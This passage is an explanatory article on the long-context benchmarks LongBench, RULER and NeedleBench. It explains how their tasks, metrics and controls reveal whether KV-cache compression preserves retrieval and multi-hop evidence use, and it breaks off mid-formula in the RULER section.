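# LongBench, NeedleBench and RULER: what they measure, and how they test whether compression preserves retrieval and multi-hop evidence use

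## Finding and combining evidence in a long input

LongBench, NeedleBench and RULER are benchmarks (sets of tasks with known answers) that measure how well a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, finds and combines information in a long input. LongBench tests question answering and summarization, mostly on real documents. RULER generates artificial tasks of any length the tester chooses. NeedleBench places separate facts, or chains of family relations, in a long text. All three matter to people who compress models to make them cheaper to run, because a compressed model can still write well after losing the ability to use part of its input.

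### Tokens, windows and the first needle test

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words, though the count for the same text can vary between models. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released in 2023, had a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a window of one million tokens.

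A large context window guarantees only that the text fits. Engineers at Anthropic describe an effect they call "context rot", in which a model recalls what is in its window less accurately as the number of tokens rises. This happens to all models, though some decline more gently than others.

Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test, from November 2023, became the usual way to measure this. The tester trims a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham to a chosen length and inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth. In Kamradt's needle, "the best thing to do" in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" The tester grades the model's answer, repeats the test for many combinations of length and depth, and shows the grades as colours on a grid. Inspect Evals' *Needle in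 a Haystack (NIAH)*, a version in a test collection that the UK government hosts, keeps Kamradt's scale, on which an unrelated answer earns 1 and a complete and accurate one earns 10.

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show two of these heatmaps. The first covers GPT-4 at 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths. GPT-4's recall weakened at long lengths when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down the document. The second covers Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths. Claude 2.1's accuracy fell progressively as the input grew.

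Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reports that the model often failed the needle test by replying that the essays gave no definitive answer. When Anthropic started the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score on the same test rose from 27% to 98%. Those words contain nothing about San Francisco, so the model must already have been able to find the needle. Anthropic's explanation is that training against unsupported claims had made the model unlikely to answer from a single out-of-place sentence. A needle score therefore depends on both whether the model can find a fact and whether it will answer from it, and compression could change either one.

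These heatmaps are out of date. In 2024, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues) found that nearly all of the 17 models it tested were close to perfect on the plain needle test (a state known as saturation), while almost all dropped sharply on harder tasks as the input grew. One reason the plain test is easy is that the needle and the question share words, as Chroma, a company that makes a search database, points out. In Kamradt's test both contain "thing to do in San Francisco", so a model can do well by matching words.

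### Five demands on one case file

A case file on a warehouse fire might be 128,000 tokens long, which is about 96,000 words or 320 pages. An investigator could ask at least five kinds of question about it.

| Demand | Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | When did the fire brigade arrive? | One sentence on page 212 |
| Find one fact among lookalikes | When did the inspector last visit the warehouse? | Inspection records for nine buildings, all in the same wording |
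| Find several separate facts | Who had a key to the warehouse? | Three statements, on pages 14, 160 and 287, with one name in each |
| Follow a chain of facts | Who runs the firm whose van stood outside? | The van's number plate on page 31, the firm that registered the plate on page 140, the firm's director on page 266 |
| Aggregate | Which person do the witnesses mention most often? | Every witness statement |

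The eight inspection records for other buildings are distractors, meaning text that resembles the needed evidence but is not the answer. A model that matches on wording alone can pick the wrong record, because all nine match equally well until the building's name is considered.

The statements about the three key holders are branched evidence, meaning separate pieces that each supply a different part of the answer. The statement on page 14 does not help a reader find the one on page 160. The van question needs a multi-hop chain, in which each fact is needed to identify the next one. A reader cannot know that page 266 matters before reading page 140, because the question does not contain the firm's name. RULER includes a simple version of such a chain. It scatters lines like X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through filler text, and the model must name every variable that holds 12345.

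Aggregation differs from the other tasks because no single passage holds the answer. RULER tests it with word counting as a stand-in for summarization, since in both tasks the relevant material makes up a large share of the input.

If the model loses access only to the registration record on page 140, it cannot answer the van question. It still has the number plate and the director's name, but nothing connects them, and the file may well name the directors of a dozen other firms. Losing only page 31 or page 266 also makes the question unanswerable, unless the file repeats the missing fact elsewhere. If the missing fact is instead the key holder on page 160, the model can still name the other two. A grader who gives partial credit awards two thirds, but one who requires all three names awards nothing, the same score as for the van question.

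Suppose each needed fact survives with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a question needs $n$ facts. The model has everything it needs for a chain with probability $p^n$. Its average score on a branched question is $p$ with partial credit, and $p^n$ if the grader requires every part. With $p = 0.9$ and three facts, that gives 73% for the chain, 90% for the branched question with partial credit, and 73% for the branched question under strict grading. With five facts, the figures are 59%, 90% and 59%. A branched test with partial credit can therefore produce a high score at a rate of loss that breaks many chains, and the two kinds of test agree only under strict grading.

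The formula assumes for simplicity that sentences survive compression independently. A compression rule that disfavours a certain kind of sentence tends to drop all such sentences or none, so total survival and total loss are both more likely than the formula predicts. The aggregation question behaves differently, because the count of names hardly changes when one sentence is dropped but becomes a guess when most of the statements are.

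### The KV cache and its size

Most compression of this kind acts on numbers that the model stores as it reads. Agrawal and Mayer (2026), in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, divide answering a request into prefill, when the model processes the whole input, and decoding, when it writes the reply one token at a time. For each token, every layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. Loosely, the key determines which later tokens will use this one, and the value is the information they get from it.

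To write the next token, the model computes one more list, the query $q$, and compares it with all the stored keys $K$. It turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to blend the stored values $V$:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}(qK^\top)\,V$$

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from step to step, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache gains one set of entries per token, so it grows linearly with the length of the input.

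The formula in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) multiplies six numbers: 2 (for key and value), the number of layers, the number of key-value heads per layer, the length of each head's list, the bytes per number, and the number of tokens. A head is one of several look-ups that a layer runs in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that compression researchers still use, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, according to the specifications in *Scalable Processing-Near-Memory for 1M-Token LLM Inference* (2025), so each layer stores 8 sets, with 128 numbers in every key and every value. At two bytes per number:

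- 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for each token
- 131,072 × 128,000 ≈ 16.8 billion bytes, or 16.8 GB, for the case file

The model's 8 billion parameters, also at two bytes each, take up about 16 GB, the same amount of memory as one case file in the cache.

Memory use grows with the number of users. A server can share one copy of the parameters among all requests, but every active request needs its own cache, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how language models work, explains. *MosaicKV* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caches for eight simultaneous requests of this length take 128 GB, or 1 TB if each request runs to a million tokens. The cache also slows generation, because the model rereads it for every token it writes. In the *MosaicKV* measurements, attention (the comparing and blending in the formula above) took 84.7% of the time between one output token and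 the next at 128,000 tokens, and 97.9% at a million.

### Four ways to shrink what a model reads

Eviction deletes some tokens' entries from the KV cache. The budget is the share of entries kept, so a 10% budget on the case file keeps the entries for 12,800 tokens, about 1.7 GB. Some rules keep the most recent tokens plus a few from the very beginning. Others score the tokens and keep those with the highest scores. SnapKV, one of the methods Agrawal and Mayer tested, scores earlier tokens by how much the end of the prompt attends to them. If a rule deletes an entry the model later needs, the model cannot recover it.

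With a rule like SnapKV's, the loss can go unnoticed because the rule keeps what is relevant to the current question. When the investigator asks about the van, the rule keeps the passages on the van and the model answers correctly. If the investigator then asks about the keys, the model has only the entries that happened to survive, and it may give two names out of three in a reply that looks complete.

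Quantization keeps every token but stores the numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the 16.8 GB to about 4.2 GB, plus a small overhead. With 4 bits, each number can take only 16 levels, which the usual method spaces evenly between the smallest and largest values in a group. A single outlier can make these levels too coarse. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 30, the levels are about 2.1 apart, and all the ordinary values get rounded to just two of them. Good methods choose their groups to isolate outliers. KIVI, for example, scales keys and values along different directions because their outliers fall in different places. *Gossamer* (2026) still attributes quantization's accuracy loss to outliers and to mismatched scales across layers and heads.

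Quantization keeps every token, so no passage goes missing. It introduces small errors throughout, but these are usually too small to change the answer to a question. Wrong answers should appear first where the relevant passage is hard to tell apart from others, as with nine inspection records that differ only in a name and a date.

Merging replaces several tokens' entries with one shared entry, typically by grouping similar entries. Agrawal and Mayer expect merging to degrade more smoothly than eviction, since some trace of every token remains, but they warn that it can lose fine detail. In the lookalike question, a similarity rule would group the near-identical inspection records together. The merged entry could preserve the fact that inspections took place while blurring the dates, which a user who asks only for the gist of the file would not notice.

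The remaining way is to shorten the text itself, before the model reads it or between turns of a conversation. For input that is too large, OpenAI's advice includes cutting repeated context and summarizing the text first. On paid Claude plans with code execution switched on, Claude automatically summarizes earlier messages as the conversation approaches the limit of the window, though Anthropic also preserves the full history for Claude to consult. The summarizer must decide what matters before the next question arrives, so even a good summary of the fire might leave out the van's number plate. A person can at least read the summary to check whether the plate is there, which isn't possible with a cache of rounded numbers.

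In ordinary use, the investigator also usually sees only the compressed model's answer, and would have to run the same question without compression or read the 320 pages to learn that a name is missing. General knowledge hides some losses too. A model that has lost the passage on how fire doors work can still answer from its training, and Hsieh and colleagues saw models rely more on such knowledge as inputs grew longer, even without compression.

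A benchmark's answers are known in advance, so we can check a model's output against them, but a low score doesn't identify the cause of the errors. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an eviction rule can fail, all of which can produce the same wrong answer and the same score. The rule may miss the evidence. It may give high scores to tokens that receive attention but have no effect on the output, such as formatting marks. Or it may break up evidence that belongs together when it fits its choices into a small budget, so that the cache keeps, for example, a key holder's surname from page 14 and half a sentence from page 287.

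## LongBench: questions on real documents

LongBench is the oldest of the three benchmarks, and its inputs are the most like what people give a chatbot to read. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) built it from 21 datasets of stories, news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts, research papers and code. They took six datasets unchanged from earlier research, adapted ten, and made five themselves. The 4,750 items are in English and Chinese. English inputs average 6,711 words, or about 8,900 tokens, and Chinese inputs average 13,386 characters.

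Several later benchmarks share the name, and a score of 60 means something different on each. Here, plain "LongBench" always means the 2023 version.

| Family | Items | Datasets, with average length in words (zh: Chinese, in characters) | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 750 | NarrativeQA 18,409; Qasper 3,619; MultiFieldQA-en 4,559; MultiFieldQA-zh 6,701 | F1 |
| Questions on several documents | 800 | HotpotQA 9,151; 2WikiMultihopQA 4,887; MuSiQue 11,214; DuReader (zh) 15,768 | F1; ROUGE-L for DuReader |
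| Summarization | 800 | GovReport 8,734; QMSum 10,614; MultiNews 2,113; VCSUM (zh) 15,380 | ROUGE-L |
| Few-shot learning | 800 | TREC 5,177; TriviaQA 8,209; SAMSum 6,258; LSHT (zh) 22,337 | Accuracy for TREC and LSHT; F1 for TriviaQA; ROUGE-L for SAMSum |
| Synthetic tasks | 600 | PassageCount 11,141; PassageRetrieval-en 9,289; PassageRetrieval-zh 6,745 | Exact match |
| Code completion | 1,000 | LCC 1,235; RepoBench-P 4,206 | Edit similarity |

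In few-shot learning, the long input consists of worked examples (between 100 and 600 for TREC), and the model has to handle one new case in the same way. In PassageRetrieval, the model reads 30 passages and a summary of one of them, and must identify the summarized passage. In PassageCount, some passages appear more than once and the model must count the different ones, which makes it an aggregation task. None of the eight models in the original evaluation got more than 6.5% of PassageCount right. Edit similarity, the metric for code, measures how few single-character changes would turn the model's line into the correct one.

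The overall LongBench score is the mean of the six family averages, and Bai and colleagues warn against relying on it. Models tend to score either high or close to zero on the synthetic tasks, so that family can decide the ranking. ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, scored 25.7 overall, and the version with a 32,000-token window scored 41.4. Nearly half of that gap comes from the synthetic family, where the averages were 4.0 and 47.7. The separate score for the multi-document family is a better measure of whether a compressed model can still combine evidence.

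### Multi-hop questions from Wikipedia

The multi-hop questions in that family come from three English datasets, all based on Wikipedia. Native speakers wrote each of HotpotQA's two-hop questions after reading two related paragraphs. 2WikiMultihopQA's questions take up to five hops and come from templates designed to prevent shortcuts, which are ways to reach the answer without following every step. MuSiQue joins simple questions into chains of up to four hops, which annotators then reworded to sound natural and to remove shortcuts.

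A two-hop question might ask where the director of a certain film was born. The article on the film gives the director's name, and the article on the director gives the birthplace.

In the source datasets, each question comes with two to four supporting paragraphs and several distracting ones. Bai and colleagues turn these into a long input in four steps:

1. They take the complete Wikipedia passages that contain those paragraphs.
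2. They put in all the supporting passages.
3. They add distracting passages until the input reaches a maximum length.
4. They shuffle the passages into a random order.

LongBench adds the supporting passages before the distracting ones, so a model with a large enough window always has the evidence it needs. It then shuffles the passages, so a compression method that keeps only the beginning and end of the input will lose supporting passages on many questions. The distracting passages are harder to rule out than the essays in Kamradt's needle test because the source datasets paired them with the question.

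Complete passages contain more text than the original paragraphs, and some of it may repeat a needed fact. If the film's article mentions where its director was born, a model can answer even if compression removes the director's entire article.

### Scoring by shared words

For short answers LongBench uses F1, which counts the words that the model's answer and the reference answer have in common. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

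$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the director in the warehouse case is Maria Keller. A model that replies "Maria Keller" gets an F1 of 100%. A model that replies "According to page 266, Maria Keller runs it" is also correct, but only two of its eight words are in the reference, so precision is 25%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 40%. A model that wrongly replies "Maria Lopez" matches one of two words, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 50%, higher than the longer correct answer's F1 of 40%.

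Bai and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model, before and after the documents, to give only the answer. They also limit its output to 32 tokens on the English multi-document questions. A model that ignores the instruction loses precision, and one that takes more than 32 tokens to reach the answer may score zero. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that LongBench scores depend partly on how well a model follows instructions, and that F1 and ROUGE-L can underrate models that write longer answers.

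Compression can change a model's style as well as its memory. F1 falls if the compressed model's answers become wordier, even if it still has all the evidence, and rises if they become terser. This is one way a compressed model can score higher than the same model with the full cache.

ROUGE-L, the metric for summaries, depends on word order too. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and computes precision and recall from the length of that sequence. If the reference is "The inspector closed the warehouse in May", the answer "In May the inspector closed the warehouse" contains the same seven words but scores 71%, because the longest shared sequence has five. "An official shut the building that spring" is a fair paraphrase but scores 14%, because it shares only "the".

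Real summaries often differ from their references in this way, which narrows the range of scores. All eight models in the original evaluation averaged between 15.2 and 24.8 on summarization, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the strongest model overall, came second to ChatGLM2-6B-32k. Bai and colleagues conclude that the summarization and code metrics are not sensitive enough to separate strong models from weak ones. These metrics are therefore unlikely to detect slight damage from compression.

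### Cutting out the middle

If an input is longer than a model's window of $M$ tokens, LongBench keeps the first $M/2$ and last $M/2$ tokens and discards the middle, because the instructions and question are usually at the beginning or end.

The truncation rule often removes evidence that multi-hop questions need. Llama2-7B-chat, one of the eight models, has a context window of about 4,000 tokens. A HotpotQA input averages 9,151 words, or roughly 12,200 tokens, so the model receives about a third of it. Because the passages are in random order, each supporting passage has about a one in three chance of being kept. A two-hop question needs both supporting passages, and the chance of keeping both is about one in nine if the two chances are independent.

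Truncation lowers summarization scores much less. Llama2-7B-chat scored 27.3 ROUGE-L on GovReport, against 29.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, although its window held only about a third of an average report. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than window size. But if losing most of a report lowers ROUGE-L by about two points, a stable GovReport score is weak evidence that a compressed model kept the report's contents.

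Bai and colleagues also truncated inputs to 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for three models that could read more. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored higher when they received more text. Bai and colleagues take this as confirmation that LongBench requires long inputs. That seems fair for the average over all tasks, but a different control casts some doubt on it for the Wikipedia questions.

### The same questions with the documents withheld

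Models are often trained on Wikipedia, so Bai and colleagues also asked the questions without the documents to see how much a model can answer from memory. The table gives the F1 score without the documents, then with them.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 31.7 → 51.6 | 28.9 → 37.7 | 15.0 → 26.9 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 25.5 → 25.4 | 28.2 → 32.8 | 9.8 → 9.4 |
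| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 17.0 → 45.1 | 19.9 → 34.0 | 7.7 → 21.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored about three fifths as high on HotpotQA without the documents as with them. Llama2-7B gained nothing from the documents on HotpotQA or MuSiQue, and a little on 2WikiMultihopQA, which has the shortest inputs of the three. This is consistent with truncation, which usually left Llama2-7B with an incomplete chain of evidence.

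A HotpotQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model used the documents, unless we also know what the same model scores without them. Imagine a compressed version of GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k that scores 45.0. It seems to keep 87% of the original's 51.6. But 31.7 of those points were available with an empty context, so the fairer measure is how much of the gain from the documents is left:

$$\frac{S_{\text{compressed}} - S_{\text{no context}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{no context}}} = \frac{45.0 - 31.7}{51.6 - 31.7} \approx 67\%$$

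So the compressed model would have lost a third of what the documents contributed. The correction has to use the no-context score of the model under test, because that score varies so much between models. ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k on HotpotQA but gained more from reading the documents, 28.1 points against 19.9. A model can also score below its no-context score if it sees a misleading fragment of the evidence. This may explain Llama2-7B's small loss on MuSiQue, or the loss may be noise.

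A large gain from supplying the documents doesn't prove that a model followed the whole chain. If it learned in training who directed the film, it needs only the article on the director and has to find just one fact. It would fail without the documents and succeed with them, just like a model that used both articles.

The questions the team wrote do better on this control. For MultiFieldQA, three doctoral students wrote questions about legal documents, government reports, encyclopedia articles and academic papers, with short definite answers and evidence at fairly random places in the text. With the documents supplied, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score rose from 15.7 to 52.3 on the English set and from 10.9 to 61.2 on the Chinese set. Most of these questions concern a single document, though, so LongBench's clearest evidence that a model is reading the text doesn't come from the questions built for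 multi-hop chains.

In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) filter out questions that a model can answer from memory. They pose each question without context and drop it if the model's answer scores above a threshold. A multi-hop question would still get through if the model remembered only the first hop.

### Controlling the length

A single average over inputs of very different lengths can hide the length at which a model begins to fail. Bai and colleagues therefore made a second selection, LongBench-E, from 13 of the English datasets. It has three length bands (up to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and above 8,000), usually with 100 items from each dataset in each band. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k averaged 51.5, 47.4 and 42.4 from the shortest band to the longest, while ChatGLM2-6B-32k's averages changed little, at 44.2, 43.4 and 43.1.

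LongBench-E's top length band, above 8,000 words, has only 13 questions from MultiFieldQA-en. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score on that dataset went from 57.4 to 43.0 and then up to 61.8 as length increased, and the final rise probably reflects the small sample more than any ability to handle long text. The bands also contain different questions, so a difference in scores between them reflects both length and difficulty. The top band starts at around 10,700 tokens, a twelfth of a 128,000-token window.

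Yang and colleagues found that a model's average on a LongBench dataset tends to match its score at whichever length has the most items, which for MultiNews is under 4,000. They also point out that when a compression method keeps a fixed number of tokens, that number can exceed the length of a short input, so the published "compressed" score mixes compressed and uncompressed runs in unknown proportions. For example, a method that keeps 4,096 tokens would not compress an average MultiNews input, which has about 2,800.

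LongBench scores can be mistaken for evidence about much longer inputs, as in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026). A.X K2, a Korean model, saves work by reading only 2,048 positions of its KV cache for each query, however long the input is. It scored 62.80 on the 2023 LongBench before its developers added this restriction and 62.99 afterwards. The report concludes that limiting attention to 1.6% of the context does not reduce quality. That percentage assumes a context of 128,000 tokens, but English LongBench inputs average about 8,900, and 2,048 positions cover nearly a quarter of that. The scores therefore support reading a quarter of a medium-length text, but give little evidence about reading 1.6% of a long one.

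100-LongBench lets the tester choose the input length. For a question on one document, the program selects the article that contains the answer, adds similar articles until the input is just under the target length, and shuffles them. There are eight tasks: two forms of key retrieval, passage retrieval, passage counting, questions on one or several documents, and summaries of one or several documents. A language model grades the summaries and the answers to questions on documents, which avoids penalizing wordiness but introduces the grader's own errors.

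Yang and colleagues also propose a new score. They measure a model's base ability as its average at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and define the LongScore at length $l$ as the relative change from there:

$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - \text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

This changes the ranking of the models. Qwen2.5-14B had a base ability of 59.1 and averaged 40.7 over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, for a LongScore of −31.1%. Llama 3.1 8B started at 44.0 and averaged 36.3, for −17.4%. Llama loses a smaller share of its base ability, but Qwen still answers more questions correctly, so somebody choosing between the two for work at these lengths might reasonably prefer Qwen.

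Yang and colleagues argue that LongScore brings out differences that raw averages hide. In their example, which compares two methods of extending a model's window, NTK had a raw average of 15.8 and PI 13.9, while their LongScores were −18.4% and −27.7%. Part of the wider gap is arithmetic, since dividing by a base ability of about 19 and expressing the result as a percentage makes any gap look about five times as large. Neither average shows that NTK's whole lead comes from one length. PI was slightly ahead at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it scored 0.4 and NTK scored 12.9. Yang and colleagues also caution that LongScore fluctuates a lot when base ability is low.

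LongScore may not show damage from compression. If a method halved a model's score at every length, including on short inputs, the LongScore would not change. A tester applying the formula to a compressed model should therefore take the base score from the same model running with its full cache.

### Multiple choice and harder questions

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu et al., 2024) no longer scores answers by word overlap. All 503 questions are multiple choice with four options, so a wordy answer is not penalized as long as it names an option. The inputs run from about 8,000 words to 2 million, with a median of 54,000. Of the questions, 175 are about a single document and 125 are about several. The other 203 cover code repositories, long conversations, tables and other structured data, and skills the model must learn from the input, such as translating from an unfamiliar language with only a vocabulary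 book.

The team wanted questions that take more than a search, and used a long filter to get them:

- 97 annotators uploaded documents that they had read or used themselves, wrote a question with four options, and marked the evidence. The guidelines told them to avoid simple retrieval and large counts.
- Three language models attempted each question. If all three got it right, the annotator had to revise it.
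- One of 24 expert reviewers then attempted it, with search tools. A correct answer within three minutes also sent it back.

Reviewers could give up on a question after 15 minutes. They answered 53.7% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The team checked 70 finished questions and found 68 completely correct.

Bai and colleagues repeated the no-context control on this version. GPT-4o scored 50.1 with the documents and 33.1 without them, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 39.4 and 30.0. Most models did little better than chance without the documents. Memory therefore matters less here than on HotpotQA.

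A weak model, however, does little better than chance even with the documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.0 with them and 25.8 without, a difference of 21 questions out of 503. A compression method could therefore wipe out the model's ability to read the documents and lower its score by only about four points. LongBench v2 is worth running on a compressed model only if the uncompressed model scores well above its own no-context score.

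The best scores have changed slowly. On the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 63.3%, but the newest models there date from July 2025. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives more recent scores for open-weight models on all 503 questions: 64.6% for Qwen3.5, 63.8% for GLM-5.1 and 62.2% for A.X K2. Neither list includes a closed model from 2026.

The gap between Qwen3.5 and A.X K2 is 12 questions, and it shrinks when items containing Chinese characters are excluded. A.X K2's developers found such characters in 87 of the 503 items, although Bai and colleagues describe the test as English. The characters occur in quoted passages, code comments and glossaries. Without those items, A.X K2 rises to 63.9% and second place, just behind Qwen3.5 at 64.2%, while GLM-5.1 drops to 63.2%. The filter also changes the mix of tasks, removing 40% of the questions on code repositories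 and none of those on long conversations. It favours the model whose developers applied it. Two LongBench v2 scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same items.

LongBench v2 cannot show how performance changes with length, because its three length groups contain different mixtures of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 67.2% on inputs under 32,000 words, 56.3% on those from 32,000 to 128,000, and 71.0% on longer ones. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing different models within one group and advise against comparing one model across groups. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), every item is also longer than 8,000 tokens, so the benchmark has no short inputs from which to estimate a model's base ability.

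LongBench v2 also truncates inputs that are too long for the model, removing the middle as the original does. Its longest group starts at 128,000 words, or about 170,000 tokens, so none of those 108 inputs fits in a 128,000-token window. In a compression study, a reference model with that window has therefore lost part of the evidence before compression begins.

### Fewer questions, and more of them

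Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) report in *MiniLongBench* that LongBench takes 15 to 30 hours to run on each of some popular models, using a machine with eight consumer graphics cards. They cut its 4,750 items to 237, which reduces the running time to 4.5% of the original.

They chose the items by how language models perform on them. They turned each text into a short list of numbers that represents its content, then fitted a statistical model from educational testing theory to the results of 20 language models on every item. The statistical model estimates how likely each language model is to get each item right. They grouped similar items and kept one from each group, which left 237. Ranking language models by their scores on these items gave an order that correlated at 0.95 with the order on the full benchmark. Using the 237 results to estimate a full LongBench score raised the correlation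 to 0.97.

Those correlations are high, but they cover more than 60 language models of very different strength, from the original Llama-7B with its 2,000-token window to DeepSeek-V3. Ranking such different models is much easier than detecting a loss of two or three points between a model and its compressed copy. MiniLongBench also keeps few multi-hop questions, with 13 from HotpotQA, 13 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 7 from MuSiQue, so a single MuSiQue answer can move that dataset's score by 14 points. The small version is useful for catching a method that badly damages the model, but a method that passes still needs testing on the full datasets.

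*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 new items built on real documents. There are five items for every combination of 25 tasks, two languages (English and Chinese) and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Every length has the same mix of tasks, so scores can be compared across lengths, unlike scores on LongBench v2.

Writing questions about a 256,000-token document by hand is slow and error-prone, so Chen and colleagues had five strong language models draft the questions, answers and explanations. Human annotators then checked the drafts, chose the best and corrected it. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct.

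The team ran 46 models, all from 2025 or earlier, three times each and averaged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 73.4, followed by GPT-5 at 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 69.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best open-weight model at 67.8. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.1 when it answered directly and 20.1 when the prompt told it to reason first.

Input length now makes little difference to the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on inputs of 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on inputs of 256,000. How much of the document a question involves still matters. Chen and colleagues label each task "partial" if the evidence is in one place and "full" if the model must combine distant parts of the text. The leading models scored 7 to 11 points lower on the full tasks.

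LongBench Pro also grades items by difficulty. An item counts as "extreme" if at most one of five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, answered it correctly. Gemini's score of 50.8 on the extreme items is low partly because its own mistakes helped to select them.

Some of the tasks come closer to branched evidence than anything in the original LongBench. In one, the model reads a summary sentence and must list every part of the document that supports it. The metric is again F1, but it counts list items instead of words, so phrasing doesn't matter and wrong items lower the score. A model that names two of three correct parts and adds nothing false has a precision of 100%, a recall of 67%, and an F1 score of 80%. An average of 80% could come from a model that always misses one part in three, or from one that finds every part four times out of five and none the fifth time, so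 a tester who needs to know how often all three parts survive compression has to check the individual answers.

Only 60 of the 1,500 items test multi-hop chains. They make up the one task of the 25 whose questions combine information from different parts of the text, with ten items at each length and half of them in Chinese. The questions are multiple choice with four options, and the documents come from the public internet, so a no-context run is as necessary here as it was for HotpotQA.

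## RULER: generated tasks at any length

LongBench's inputs are only as long as the documents they come from, and a model can answer some of the questions from memory. RULER largely avoids both problems by generating its inputs. The tester chooses a length, and a program plants a few facts in enough filler to reach it. Most of the planted facts are random numbers, codes or words, so a model cannot have learned them in training. Hsieh and colleagues sort RULER's tasks into four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering.

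### The 13 standard tasks

The program has settings such as the number of needles and the kind of filler, so it can produce any number of variants. Hsieh and colleagues fixed 13 of them for their evaluation, and a published "RULER score" normally means the average over those 13. They ran eight open models on an initial 18 variants and dropped several whose scores closely tracked those of a similar task. They also chose tasks that most models do well at 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for the score to fall as the input grows.

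The examples in this table are shortened. Real numbers have seven digits and real codes have 32.

| Category | Task | Filler | Planted text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passkey | Five short sentences, repeated | The magic number for *harbour* is 4821 | 4821 |
| Retrieval | Plain needle | Paul Graham's essays | The magic number for *harbour* is 4821 | 4821 |
| Retrieval | Needle with a code | Essays | The magic word for *harbour* is 7f3a-90c2 | 7f3a-90c2 |
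| Retrieval | Multi-key, four needles | Essays | *harbour* is 4821, *violin* is 1150, and two more | The number for *violin* |
| Retrieval | Multi-key, words and numbers | Only other needles | *harbour* is 4821, *violin* is 1150, *pepper* is 9037, and so on | The number for *violin* |
| Retrieval | Multi-key, codes | Only other needles | 7f3a is 90c2, b81e is 44d0, and so on | The code for b81e |
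| Retrieval | Multi-value | Essays | *harbour* is 4821, *harbour* is 6033, and two more for *harbour* | All four numbers |
| Retrieval | Multi-query | Essays | Four words with one number each | All four numbers |
| Tracing | Variable tracking | Five short sentences, repeated | X1 = 70614, X2 = X1, and so on to X5 = X4 | X1, X2, X3, X4, X5 |
| Aggregation | Common words | None | A numbered list in which ten words occur 30 times each and the others three times each | The ten words |
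| Aggregation | Frequent words | None | Made-up words, some much more frequent than others | The three most frequent |
| Questions | One-hop question | Other paragraphs from SQuAD | The paragraph with the answer | A short phrase |
| Questions | Two-hop question | Other paragraphs from HotpotQA | The paragraphs with the evidence | A short phrase |

In RULER's multi-key needle task, the model returns a single number and the other needles are distractors, as in the question about the warehouse's last inspection. The multi-value and multi-query tasks have branched evidence, because the model must return four numbers from four places. In multi-value, one question has several answers, like the question about who had a key. In multi-query, the prompt names four words and the model must find the number for each.

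Evicting a distractor makes a multi-key task easier because the model has one fewer wrong answer to choose from. In a multi-value or multi-query task, the model loses a quarter of the credit if eviction deletes one of the four needles.

Variable tracking is the only one of RULER's 13 tasks that the program generates as a multi-hop chain. HotpotQA's questions also nominally require two hops, but a model may remember the facts for one or both from training.

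The two word-counting tasks change differently as the input grows. In the common-words task, the ten answers always fill 300 places in the list. The program lengthens the input by adding more of the rare words, so the answers become a smaller share of it. In the frequent-words task the proportions stay the same at every length. If the text has $N$ words, the $k$-th most frequent one occurs

$$\frac{N k^{-\alpha}}{\zeta(\alpha)}$$

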